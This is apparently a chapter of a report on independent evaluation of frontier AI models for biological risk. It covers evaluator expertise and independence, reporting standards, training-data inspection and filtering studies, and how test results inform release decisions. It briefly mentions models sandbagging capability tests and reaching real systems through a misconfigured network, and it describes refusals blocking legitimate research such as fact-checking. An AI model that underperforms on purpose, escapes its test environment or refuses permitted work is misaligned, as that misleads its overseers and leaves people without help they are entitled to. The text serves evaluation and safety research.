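Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should use "qualified" independent evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence these evaluators need. In biology, one person rarely has all the necessary skills. A virologist may never have run a language model as an agent, and an engineer who has may not notice that the model's laboratory plan would fail.

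### The skills an evaluation needs

| Expertise | Where evaluators need it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Choosing which actors and tasks to test | The test covers steps that would never have stopped an attacker |
| Laboratory biology | Writing questions and judging advice | Graders accept plans that would fail at the bench |
| Computational biology | Testing design tools, and agents that use them | Badly prepared data makes a capable tool look weak |
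| Machine-learning engineering | Elicitation and running the tests | Broken software makes a capable model look weak |
| Statistics | Choosing sample sizes and interpreting scores | Chance differences look like progress, or a small trial looks like proof of safety |
| Security | Isolating the tests and storing the results | A model reaches real systems, or hazardous answers leak |

Several of these failures have already happened. Experts' coding mistakes lowered the human baseline for ABC-Bench, and a misconfigured network let Anthropic's models reach real systems.

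Statistical mistakes can be harder to spot. Suppose two experts read the same 1,000 answers, each marks 100 of them as hazardous, and their verdicts match on 850. Agreement of 85% sounds good, but they would have agreed on 82% by marking answers at random, and only 25 answers are on both experts' hazardous lists. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

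A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An evaluator who reported only the 85% figure would hide how little the experts agreed about which answers were dangerous.

Specialist evaluators therefore hire from several fields. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio tripled its AI team in 2025 and recruited in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy.

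### Turning a threat model into questions

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) is a set of 1,010 prompts that two private firms derived from a threat model. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe B3's first trial run in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They thought that earlier benchmarks asked unconnected questions, ignored differences in attackers' abilities and left out the non-biological parts of a plot. Earlier benchmarks also mostly checked whether an answer was right, not whether it was better than what a person could find without AI.

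The B3 team divided the path to harm into categories, each category into elements, each element into tasks, and each task into queries, the things somebody would need to find out. For a wedding cake, one category might be delivery, an element of it keeping the cake cool, a task choosing a vehicle, and a query how long buttercream holds its shape at 25°C. A list written only by bakers might have left out the vehicle. The team then turned the queries into prompts, aiming for ones that ordinary search tools couldn't answer.

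B3 has no answer key. That makes the question set less hazardous, because anyone who stole it would get no answers, but it also means that people have to do the grading. For the trial run, the team recruited 15 specialists. Some had PhD-level training in microbiology or a related field, while others knew about biodefence or about the covert operations of terrorists and states. They rated each answer on five scales:

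- accuracy, from 0 to 10
- completeness, from 0 to 10
- novelty, from 0 to 5
- the likelihood that a typical user would accept the answer, from 0 to 100
- how hazardous the answer would be if it became public, from 0 to 10.

After the team removed refusals and nonsensical answers, 942 answers remained. Each specialist received roughly 200 to 400 of them, so an answer got between three and six ratings on average. If a rating took three minutes, the grading would have taken 150 to 300 hours. Evaluators can't repeat that much grading for every version of every model, although they can rerun the Virology Capabilities Test each time.

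The fourth scale is a good idea, since an accurate answer that the user ignores provides no uplift. But it records a specialist's guess about how other people would behave, and specialists can guess badly, as virologists did when they forecast the results of Active Site's trial.

The trial run also showed why evaluators need software engineers. Three of the specialists used a prototype rating program that sometimes skipped questions, and all three eventually switched to the older program. The team had prepared backup copies in case this happened.

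### Developers, independent organisations and governments

| | Developers' own teams | Independent organisations | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Know the model best; may need to bring in biologists | Often deep in one field | Can combine technical and security specialists |
| Independence | Work for the company whose product they test | Separate, but usually need the company's permission to test before release | No commercial stake, but subject to political priorities |
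| Funding | The company | Grants, donations and sometimes fees from developers | Taxpayers |
| Classified knowledge | Usually only through a government partner | Usually none | Can employ people with security clearance |

Classified knowledge matters most in threat analysis. A government may know from intelligence or past weapons programmes which steps real groups have failed at, while others must infer this from public cases. But an institute that relies on classified knowledge can't fully explain its conclusions, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

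The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that internal teams normally assess both capabilities and safeguards. In its view, outsiders can confirm the results, make the methods more independent and add expertise "where appropriate". The Forum represents developers, who under this arrangement would largely decide when outside assessment is appropriate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen. This is an overstatement, because RAND, for example, started its study of agents and biological tools on its own initiative and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. The claim is closer to the truth for tests before release, which usually need the developer's cooperation. The Federation proposes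 a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Funding matters because many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

Government institutes can also depend on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines joint testing by national institutes and argues that independence depends on who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access. Kenya got model access through an exercise on AI agents, but the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A country in that position can take part in a test but may be unable to repeat it.

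### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published the AEF-1 standard and a checklist in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit that also evaluates models, founded and chairs the Forum.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups its requirements under five headings:

- Access and resources: the evaluator gets enough of both and discloses any shortfall.
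- Conflicts of interest: the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and payment never depends on the findings.
- Autonomy: the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its own reports.
- Transparency: readers learn which tests the evaluator ran, with what settings, and what the results were.
- Sensitive information: the evaluator may withhold hazardous or confidential material but says whether doing so affects the conclusions.

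SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which companies are in each group. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio's full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members share staff, board members and donors with one another and with the AI industry. Bak-Coleman looks for gaps in AEF-1 in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The standard's employment question covers only people who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses those who have just left the company or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats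 interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

One such case comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. An evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this. Readers could learn of the talks only because METR disclosed more than the question required. AEF-1 also does not expressly prevent a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor owned.

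These are real gaps, and adding a time limit and a question about job offers would fix the first. The ties don't show that any particular finding was wrong. SecureBio told OpenAI about a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra and then published the finding, which a captured evaluator would have been less likely to do. The hardest problem that Bak-Coleman raises is future access, because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to be gentle with this one. Disclosure forms can't remove that incentive. Long-term access agreements might help if the company couldn't cancel them after a bad report.

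The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators is stricter in one respect, because it says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. It also asks companies to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer can undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluators' notes and records too tightly.

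Editorial control varies. For Claude Mythos 5.1's system card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this arrangement and is not paid for it. Even so, such a summary deserves less weight as independent evidence than a report whose wording the developer couldn't change.

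### Reproducibility and secrecy

Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. But in biology, full publication could reveal a list of dangerous questions, show attackers which model answers them, or put the test into future models' training data.

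The B3 team withheld the name of the model it tested because the model refused so rarely that its results might attract the wrong people. As a result, nobody else can repeat the trial run or check whether the model was typical. Withholding the name may have only a modest benefit, because the model was openly available and anyone could discover how rarely it refused.

Commercial secrecy can remove even more from a published evaluation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which doesn't concern biology, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe the important missing evidence. Readers know roughly how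 much they are taking on trust, but they can't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

Some details help readers but are of little use to attackers. A working group on biological evaluations, described by NTI (2026), wants to make results easier to compare. It points out that a score applies to a particular system, including its instructions, tools, settings and safeguards, under a particular test procedure. Evaluators can usually publish most of these details without revealing any test questions. The group uses only public information and reviews its documents before circulating them.

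Where the details must stay secret, someone trustworthy can inspect them. Financial auditors, for example, read confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors rely on. Brundage (2026) notes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food.

### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies this idea to chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies in developing it. Its checklist has 28 questions in six groups, though not all apply to every test.

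| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, any results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question with a response |
| Test design and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, quality checks, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the methods used to get the best performance |
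| Model performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusions, what would disprove them, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

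These questions address gaps in real reports. For its o3 report, for example, OpenAI changed a public test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but without a full description of the change, outsiders couldn't compare the score with earlier ones.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement in the report. The B3 team could have handled the name of its model this way. An institute could have checked the model version and the ratings, and its statement would have given readers some assurance without identifying the model.

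The arrangement depends on finding a third party with the right expertise, enough time and no stake in the result. The public gets a second opinion but can't see the evidence behind it. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a badly designed test. The report would still be useful, because readers could see that the test was bad.

### When safeguards block the evaluators

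Safeguards on closed models prevent some researchers from getting results. When Lee and colleagues asked closed models to choose biological tools for tasks with possible harmful uses, the models' refusals or separate content filters blocked much of the work. They also often blocked tasks in which agents had to operate the tools, especially on viral proteins. The study is therefore better evidence of what open-weight models can do in these areas than of what the leading closed models can do.

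Refusals can also make published research less accurate. After refusals ended the AI-assisted fact-checking of the biosecurity review, Turner had to hope that peer review would catch any remaining mistakes.

One remedy is verified access, in which the developer confirms who a researcher is and then relaxes some safeguards for that person. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* shows how this could work without giving researchers access to everything. BioTIER, its refusal test, has three groups of prompts. Models should refuse the first group no matter who asks. The second group has 149 prompts about research knowledge that someone could misuse, which models should refuse to give the public but provide to verified researchers. The third has 144 harmless biology prompts, some of them close to sensitive topics, which models should always answer.

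Some of RAND's blocked work probably belongs in the second group, and verified access would help. Turner's fact-checking looks more like the third. Nobody should need special permission to check a statistic against a published paper, so a more accurate safeguard would be the better remedy.

Developers have begun to offer access to verified users. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* lists "trusted access" among the company's methods, and Anthropic gives vetted users access to Mythos models. NTI's *Risky Business* asks how OpenAI will vet applicants and how quickly it could detect and stop someone who abused the programme. A verified user's account would be particularly valuable to an attacker who stole it, so developers would need to monitor verified users as well as check their identity.

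A developer that vets its own evaluators could turn away its critics. It might also favour well-known universities over independent researchers and institutes in poorer countries, because the universities are easier to check. An outside body, perhaps like the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, could vet researchers once on behalf of all developers, but each company would have to agree to accept its decisions.

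## What can inspecting training data show?

Evaluators use benchmarks, agent tasks and human trials to examine a finished model. They can also examine its training data, which is the text, code, images or biological sequences it learned from.

Evaluators might inspect a model's training data for three reasons. The data can help them anticipate what the model has learned, and so decide which abilities to test. It can show whether test questions leaked into training, which would make the model's score too high. It can also help them verify a developer's claim to have excluded hazardous material.

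A summary of the training data may be enough for an evaluator to choose which abilities to test, but to check whether test questions leaked into it, the evaluator has to search the data itself. Verifying that certain material was excluded is harder still, because the evaluator has to show that it is absent from a collection that may contain hundreds of millions of documents.

### Three levels of disclosure

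Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer might disclose about its training data into three levels. Much of this information concerns "dual-use" material, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The last column of the table shows what an evaluator could reasonably conclude from each level.

| Level | What the developer discloses | What an evaluator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics that remain, subjects covered in later training | Which abilities to test first, but not whether the list is accurate |
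| Substantial | The share of dual-use material, an estimate of how much got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and type of data | Roughly how much relevant material the model saw, and where the filters probably have gaps |
| Comprehensive | A full breakdown of the data, the methods for selecting, filtering and generating it, and controlled querying | Whether particular material is present, and whether the developer's account is accurate |

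If a developer says only that it excluded hazardous virology, an evaluator can't tell whether it removed ten thousand documents or ten million, or how many it missed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they found it or how they checked that the filter worked.

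Substantial disclosure would let evaluators estimate how much hazardous material remains after filtering. For example, if 1 in every 1,000 documents in a collection of 400 million is hazardous and the filter catches 95% of the hazardous ones, 20,000 remain. Figures for each language would help too, because a filter built around English keywords may miss the same material in Russian or Chinese.

As of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have gone beyond minimal disclosure of its training data. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for no more disclosure at Access Level 2 than at Level 1, and for a detailed breakdown at Level 3. This skips the substantial level of disclosure, which is unfortunate because an estimate of how much hazardous material got past the filters would be very useful to an evaluator and would reveal little about how the developer built its dataset. Charnock and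 colleagues think developers could probably manage the risks of disclosing this much, and they point out that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to give evaluation teams training data where appropriate.

### Searching data without receiving it

Controlled querying lets an evaluator search a dataset that stays on the developer's computers. The evaluator gets back a limited answer, such as a count or a short excerpt. For example, they could ask how many documents came from a website that the developer says it excluded.

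One clear match in the training data disproves a developer's claim to have removed everything from a particular website. Finding no matches is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the material may use different words, be in another language or appear only in an image.

An evaluator could also ask for a random sample of documents and read them. If none of n documents is hazardous, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the hazardous share of the whole collection is below roughly

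3 / n

Finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 3,000 would therefore put their share of the collection below 0.1%. In a collection of 400 million, that still allows up to 400,000 hazardous documents. Lowering the limit to 4,000 would require reading 300,000 documents and finding none that are hazardous.

Sampling works better if the evaluator first narrows the search. Suppose 8% of the documents, or 32 million, contain words that often appear in hazardous texts. If a sample of 3,000 from this group contained no hazardous documents, the upper limit on their number would be about 32,000 instead of 400,000. This works only if nearly all the hazardous documents contain some of those words.

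The evaluator also has to trust that the developer trained the model on this dataset. Zero-knowledge proofs, one of the privacy tools that Charnock and colleagues mention, might eventually help by proving a statement about data without revealing the data.

Queries can also expose the evaluator's secrets, since searching a developer's data for a private test question reveals that question to the developer. The evaluator could send a digital fingerprint of the question instead, but a simple fingerprint matches only identical text and would miss a paraphrase.

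### Leaked test questions

If an evaluator can identify which questions leaked, they can correct the score. Suppose that 60 of a test's 300 questions appeared in the training data, and that a model gets 95% of those right and 50% of the others:

overall score = 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

The model's score on the questions it had not seen, 50%, is the better estimate of its ability. It could still be off, because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

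Leaks are harder to define in biology. Two viruses can have almost the same genetic sequence, so a model may do well on one because it trained on the other. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu et al., 2026) warns that dividing sequences into training and test sets at random often puts near-duplicates in both, which makes models look better at handling unfamiliar viruses than they are. The benchmark has stricter versions that keep whole groups of related viruses, or all the most recently discovered ones, out of the training set. The 66 genome models tested did much worse on these versions.

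Even a perfect search for leaked test questions would not detect every inflated score. On WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to possible threats, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model could learn this habit from ordinary exam questions without seeing the test. To filter out questions that can be guessed without being read, the researchers showed three other models only the answer options and dropped the questions that all three guessed correctly.

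Evaluators who can't search the training data can still write new questions or keep their existing ones private, as SecureBio does. This is often easier than getting access to a developer's dataset, but it doesn't help with older public tests that people still use to compare models.

### Removing hazardous text from a language model

O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford provide some of the clearest evidence that training data limits what a language model knows. They trained several models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of text, one on the full collection of documents and the others on filtered versions.

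The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. In some versions, a small language model then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

Each main model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, in which models judged each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

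The exclusion was also harder to undo than safeguards added after training. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on related biology texts, over ten times as much as models with the best of those other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is still not a large amount in absolute terms.

These models were far less capable than today's frontier models, worked only with text and had not been trained as chatbots. The main test used multiple-choice questions to measure factual knowledge, not practical help. The study is good evidence that excluding data from training can keep specific knowledge out of a small model, but weaker evidence about a frontier model that can infer facts missing from its training data.

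Excluding data may also work only for some kinds of behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exclusion works well for precise scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents. Rudeness and a willingness to go along with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge, so removing examples of them may not help.

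### Removing viral data from protein models

Developers of biological models have relied on excluding training data more than on any other safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Published results show that ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins changed little.

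*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if it had been trained on the excluded viral genomes. A poor score on viral sequences might mean that the exclusion worked, or that the model would have been poor at them anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers need two models that differ only in their training data.

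Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from SecureBio and the AI Security Institute, trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on a full protein database and others on versions with viral proteins removed. The narrowest exclusion covered proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest covered all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The researchers also dropped test proteins nearly identical to ones in the training data, so that memorization wouldn't inflate the scores.

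The models had three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a protein, ranking the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The next table shows the increase in rank correlation on the mutation task between the smallest and largest models.

| | Full database | All viral proteins excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

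The models without viral data got only 36% of the improvement on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%) but almost all of it on other proteins. Excluding the data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 in the largest model and by 0.068 in the model with 650 million parameters. The reduction wasn't statistically significant in the three smaller models, because they had learned little about the effects of viral mutations even with the data.

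One family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss on mutations, and some other families showed almost none. Wider exclusions had diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter model, excluding 42 times as many proteins made the loss on the fill-in task only about 1.6 times as large.

The model's performance fell mostly on the viral families that Maiwald and colleagues had removed from the training data. This suggests that a protein model's knowledge of a viral family depends largely on data from that family, which is encouraging for anyone who inspects training data to predict a model's abilities. However, the researchers ran each training setup only once, and they used a single model design, so other kinds of model may generalise more.

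They also found that someone could restore the lost performance at modest cost, so they don't consider exclusion a robust safeguard by itself.

Ye and colleagues provide further evidence that training data can matter more than model size. They retrained a small genome model on a more diverse set of species, and it outperformed the much larger original version by 67.5% on their benchmark. A regulator who ranked the two models by parameter count alone would have put them in the wrong order.

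### Why clean data doesn't prove that a model is safe

A recent cybersecurity case shows how much ability a model can have even when material is excluded from its training data. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback.

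As this training continued, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had intended to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security-related material in the model's general data and security tasks in its training exercises. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

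Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the exclusion | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The exclusion removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the model had gained over K3, or about a sixth. Failures doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which makes the effect look larger, but the released model's 81% success rate matters most in judging whether it is dangerous. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models.

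Related data probably explains much of the remaining ability. Exploiting a flaw requires a good understanding of how software works, which a model also needs for ordinary programming. Moonshot couldn't have removed everything that helps the model with hacking without ruining its ability to program.

O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about biological threats to filtered training data, hoping to confuse the model further. Instead, the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge test often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit weaknesses in the test. If so, the rise partly reflected flaws in the test, but it shows that a score can increase without any accurate hazardous text in the data. Filtering protein data only by the label "virus" also leaves some similar material behind, because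 relatives of viral proteins occur in other organisms.

Training at other stages can matter just as much. Moonshot made its cuts after training K3 on the original data, and the cuts couldn't reliably remove the knowledge K3 had gained from it. An inspection can also go out of date if the developer continues training after the evaluator leaves, or if a customer adds data. Text generated by another model might also pass on knowledge from documents that never appeared in the dataset the evaluator searched.

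A model can also use information that was not in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the right scientific abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when they received the abstract. An agent with web search could find such a text itself, so filtering its training data might do little to limit what a user can get from it.

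This worry matters less when a text is easy to find, because the user could read it without the model, which would then provide little uplift. But novices don't always know what to look for, and help with finding information may account for much of the uplift in the computer-based trials. For closed models, the ability to use supplied texts could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could exclude dual-use knowledge from a model and give only trusted users a version connected to a database that contains it.

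Filters miss some harmful documents and flag some harmless ones. In the second phase of training in O'Brien and colleagues' study, keywords alone flagged 9.36% of the documents. When a small language model checked the flagged documents, the filter removed only 4.96% of all documents, so nearly half of those the keywords flagged were apparently harmless.

Such false alarms are hard to avoid when hazardous documents are rare. In the collection of 400 million documents, a filter that catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would remove 380,000 hazardous documents and about 8 million harmless ones. A stricter filter would catch more hazardous documents but discard more ordinary biology, which medical researchers may want the model to be trained on.

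It is also unsafe to infer that a model has learned something dangerous because its training data contains hazardous material, since a model doesn't necessarily learn everything in its data. For example, Maiwald and colleagues chose a family of protein models that is relatively poor at viral proteins even when trained on viral data. Finding hazardous material in a dataset is still a good reason to test the model.

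### What EU law requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The rule has applied since August 2025, and it covers open-weight models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must include:

- the main datasets, with more detail about public ones than about licensed or private ones
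- the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content, usually the top 10% by amount
- basic information about any data from the developer's own users or from other AI models
- the amount of text, images and other types of data, within one of three very broad ranges
- steps to comply with copyright law and remove illegal content.

The summary must cover every stage of training. Developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, list individual works, or include material that the model only retrieves during use.

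The summaries are mainly meant to help people exercise their legal rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use them to study a model's risks, but none of the required items covers dual-use topics or the exclusion of hazardous biology. A summary might show that a scientific publisher's website supplied a lot of text without showing whether the developer removed the virology papers. A small specialist website might fall outside the top 10% and not appear at all.

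The summary is therefore less useful to an evaluator of biological risk than even the minimal disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, though it may still help the evaluator form more specific questions. Like the Code of Practice, the rule doesn't cover most biological design tools.

Developers were slow to comply at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

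The EU's AI Office, which supervises the rule, can verify that a developer has completed the summary correctly and demand corrections. This is much less than an audit of the dataset, and the office will not check whether a developer used particular works.

### Objections to disclosure

A developer's methods for selecting and filtering data are valuable trade secrets. Comprehensive disclosure would let competitors copy them, and the Commission designed its template partly to prevent this. Trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to letting an evaluator run controlled queries under a confidentiality agreement, although a long series of queries could still reveal a good deal about the dataset. It is also a weaker objection to disclosure for biological models whose developers use public databases, because naming a well-known database reveals little.

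Developers also have a safety reason for secrecy, since a full list of the documents they considered too hazardous for their models would be useful to somebody planning harm. O'Brien and colleagues didn't release the documents they had removed, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld both their models and their excluded data. Developers can describe an exclusion publicly in general terms, but the details should go only to evaluators who can keep them secure.

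Authors and publishers want to know whether developers used their copyrighted work, but a developer may worry that a detailed answer will lead to a lawsuit. Sending an evaluator the whole dataset also creates another copy of everything in it, which controlled querying avoids.

Training data can include personal information and conversations with users, so a search tool for evaluators could be used to look people up. A developer can reduce this risk by returning counts instead of passages, blocking searches for names and logging queries. These limits make some checks harder. For example, an evaluator who sees only that 400 documents match a query can't tell whether they are laboratory manuals or newspaper articles.

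There is also too much data for people to read. A person who read one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read 400 million documents. Software is much faster. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole collection in about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. A frontier developer may have a much larger dataset, but it also has many more chips. Chips are probably less scarce than experts who can judge the borderline documents and estimate how often the software is wrong.

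### Using the data and the test results together

Inspection is most useful when evaluators compare it with what the model does. Each combination of results suggests a different next step:

| | Low score on capability tests | High score on capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous material apparently excluded | The model probably lacks the knowledge, so test it again with web search and other tools | Look for filter errors, related data and leaked questions |
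| Hazardous material present | Look for weak elicitation, refusals and sandbagging, especially if the model is large | The capability is probably real, but check for leaked questions |

Inspecting training data adds most to an ordinary evaluation in the bottom-left case. A low score looks much less reassuring if the model trained on thousands of relevant papers and does well in neighbouring subjects.

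Clean data can bear only so much weight. In the earlier example of a hard test, which 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass, a pass raised the chance of danger from 20% to 80%. If an inspection had first persuaded the evaluator to lower the 20% to 5%, the chance after a pass would be

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

The clean data makes a real difference, but 46% is still far too high for the evaluator to dismiss the test result.

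An evaluator can also inspect a dataset before training begins. If the filter has a serious gap, the developer can fix it without having to train a new model. Searching the data can also provide direct evidence of leaked test questions, which a test score alone can't.

Testing is still essential when the danger depends on more than a model's stored knowledge. Inspecting a dataset can't show how well an agent uses a design tool, whether a novice can follow the agent's advice or how often the agent's safeguards fail. For an open-weight model, only an experiment like BioRiskEval can show whether excluding data from training still has an effect after the model is modified.

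When a developer relies on excluding material from the training data, the most informative evidence is a comparison like Moonshot's of test scores for versions trained with and without it. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same figures. Outsiders can test the released version of an open-weight model, but they need the developer's cooperation to check the unreleased one.

Training a second frontier model from scratch for this comparison would be very expensive. A developer could instead train a pair of smaller models, as Maiwald and colleagues did, but in their study the effect of excluding data grew with model size. A small pair might therefore show almost no loss of capability even if the same exclusion would have a large effect on the full-sized model.

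## How do evaluation results lead to decisions?

Before a release, a developer has to decide which capability thresholds its model has reached, what safeguards it needs and who may use it. The evidence comes from benchmarks, expert ratings, human trials and perhaps a search of the training data, and it rarely all supports the same conclusion. Anthropic published its reasoning about biology for three successive versions of its most capable model, in June, September and November 2026, so outsiders can see how it weighed conflicting results.

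### Combining imperfect tests

A developer may treat a model as dangerous because tests showed that it has a dangerous capability, or because the tests couldn't rule it out. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards for the second reason. If all of a developer's tests have become too easy, the developer can't rule out any dangerous capability, even if its model is harmless.

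Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence, as long as they measure different things. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this:

odds after the tests = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

where each LR, or likelihood ratio, is how many times likelier a dangerous model is to pass that test than a harmless one. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, which is odds of 0.25, and the model passes three tests with a ratio of 3 each. The odds rise to 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, or a chance of 87%. But if all three are written virology tests, and any model that passes one passes the others, the second and third add nothing. The odds rise only to 0.75, a chance of 43%. A developer therefore learns more from adding a laboratory trial or a panel of sceptical experts than from adding a fourth question set.

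In practice nobody knows these ratios, so developers rely on judgement. They can also avoid some of the hard questions. Anthropic, for example, says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it leaves the public less sure of what the model can do.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

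Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of weapon | Already known | New |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| How much help | Significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Enough to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists |

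Both concern weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic explained some of CB-2's vaguer terms. The weapons it means could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds.

Anthropic also compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

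### Why Mythos 5.1 reached CB-1 but not CB-2

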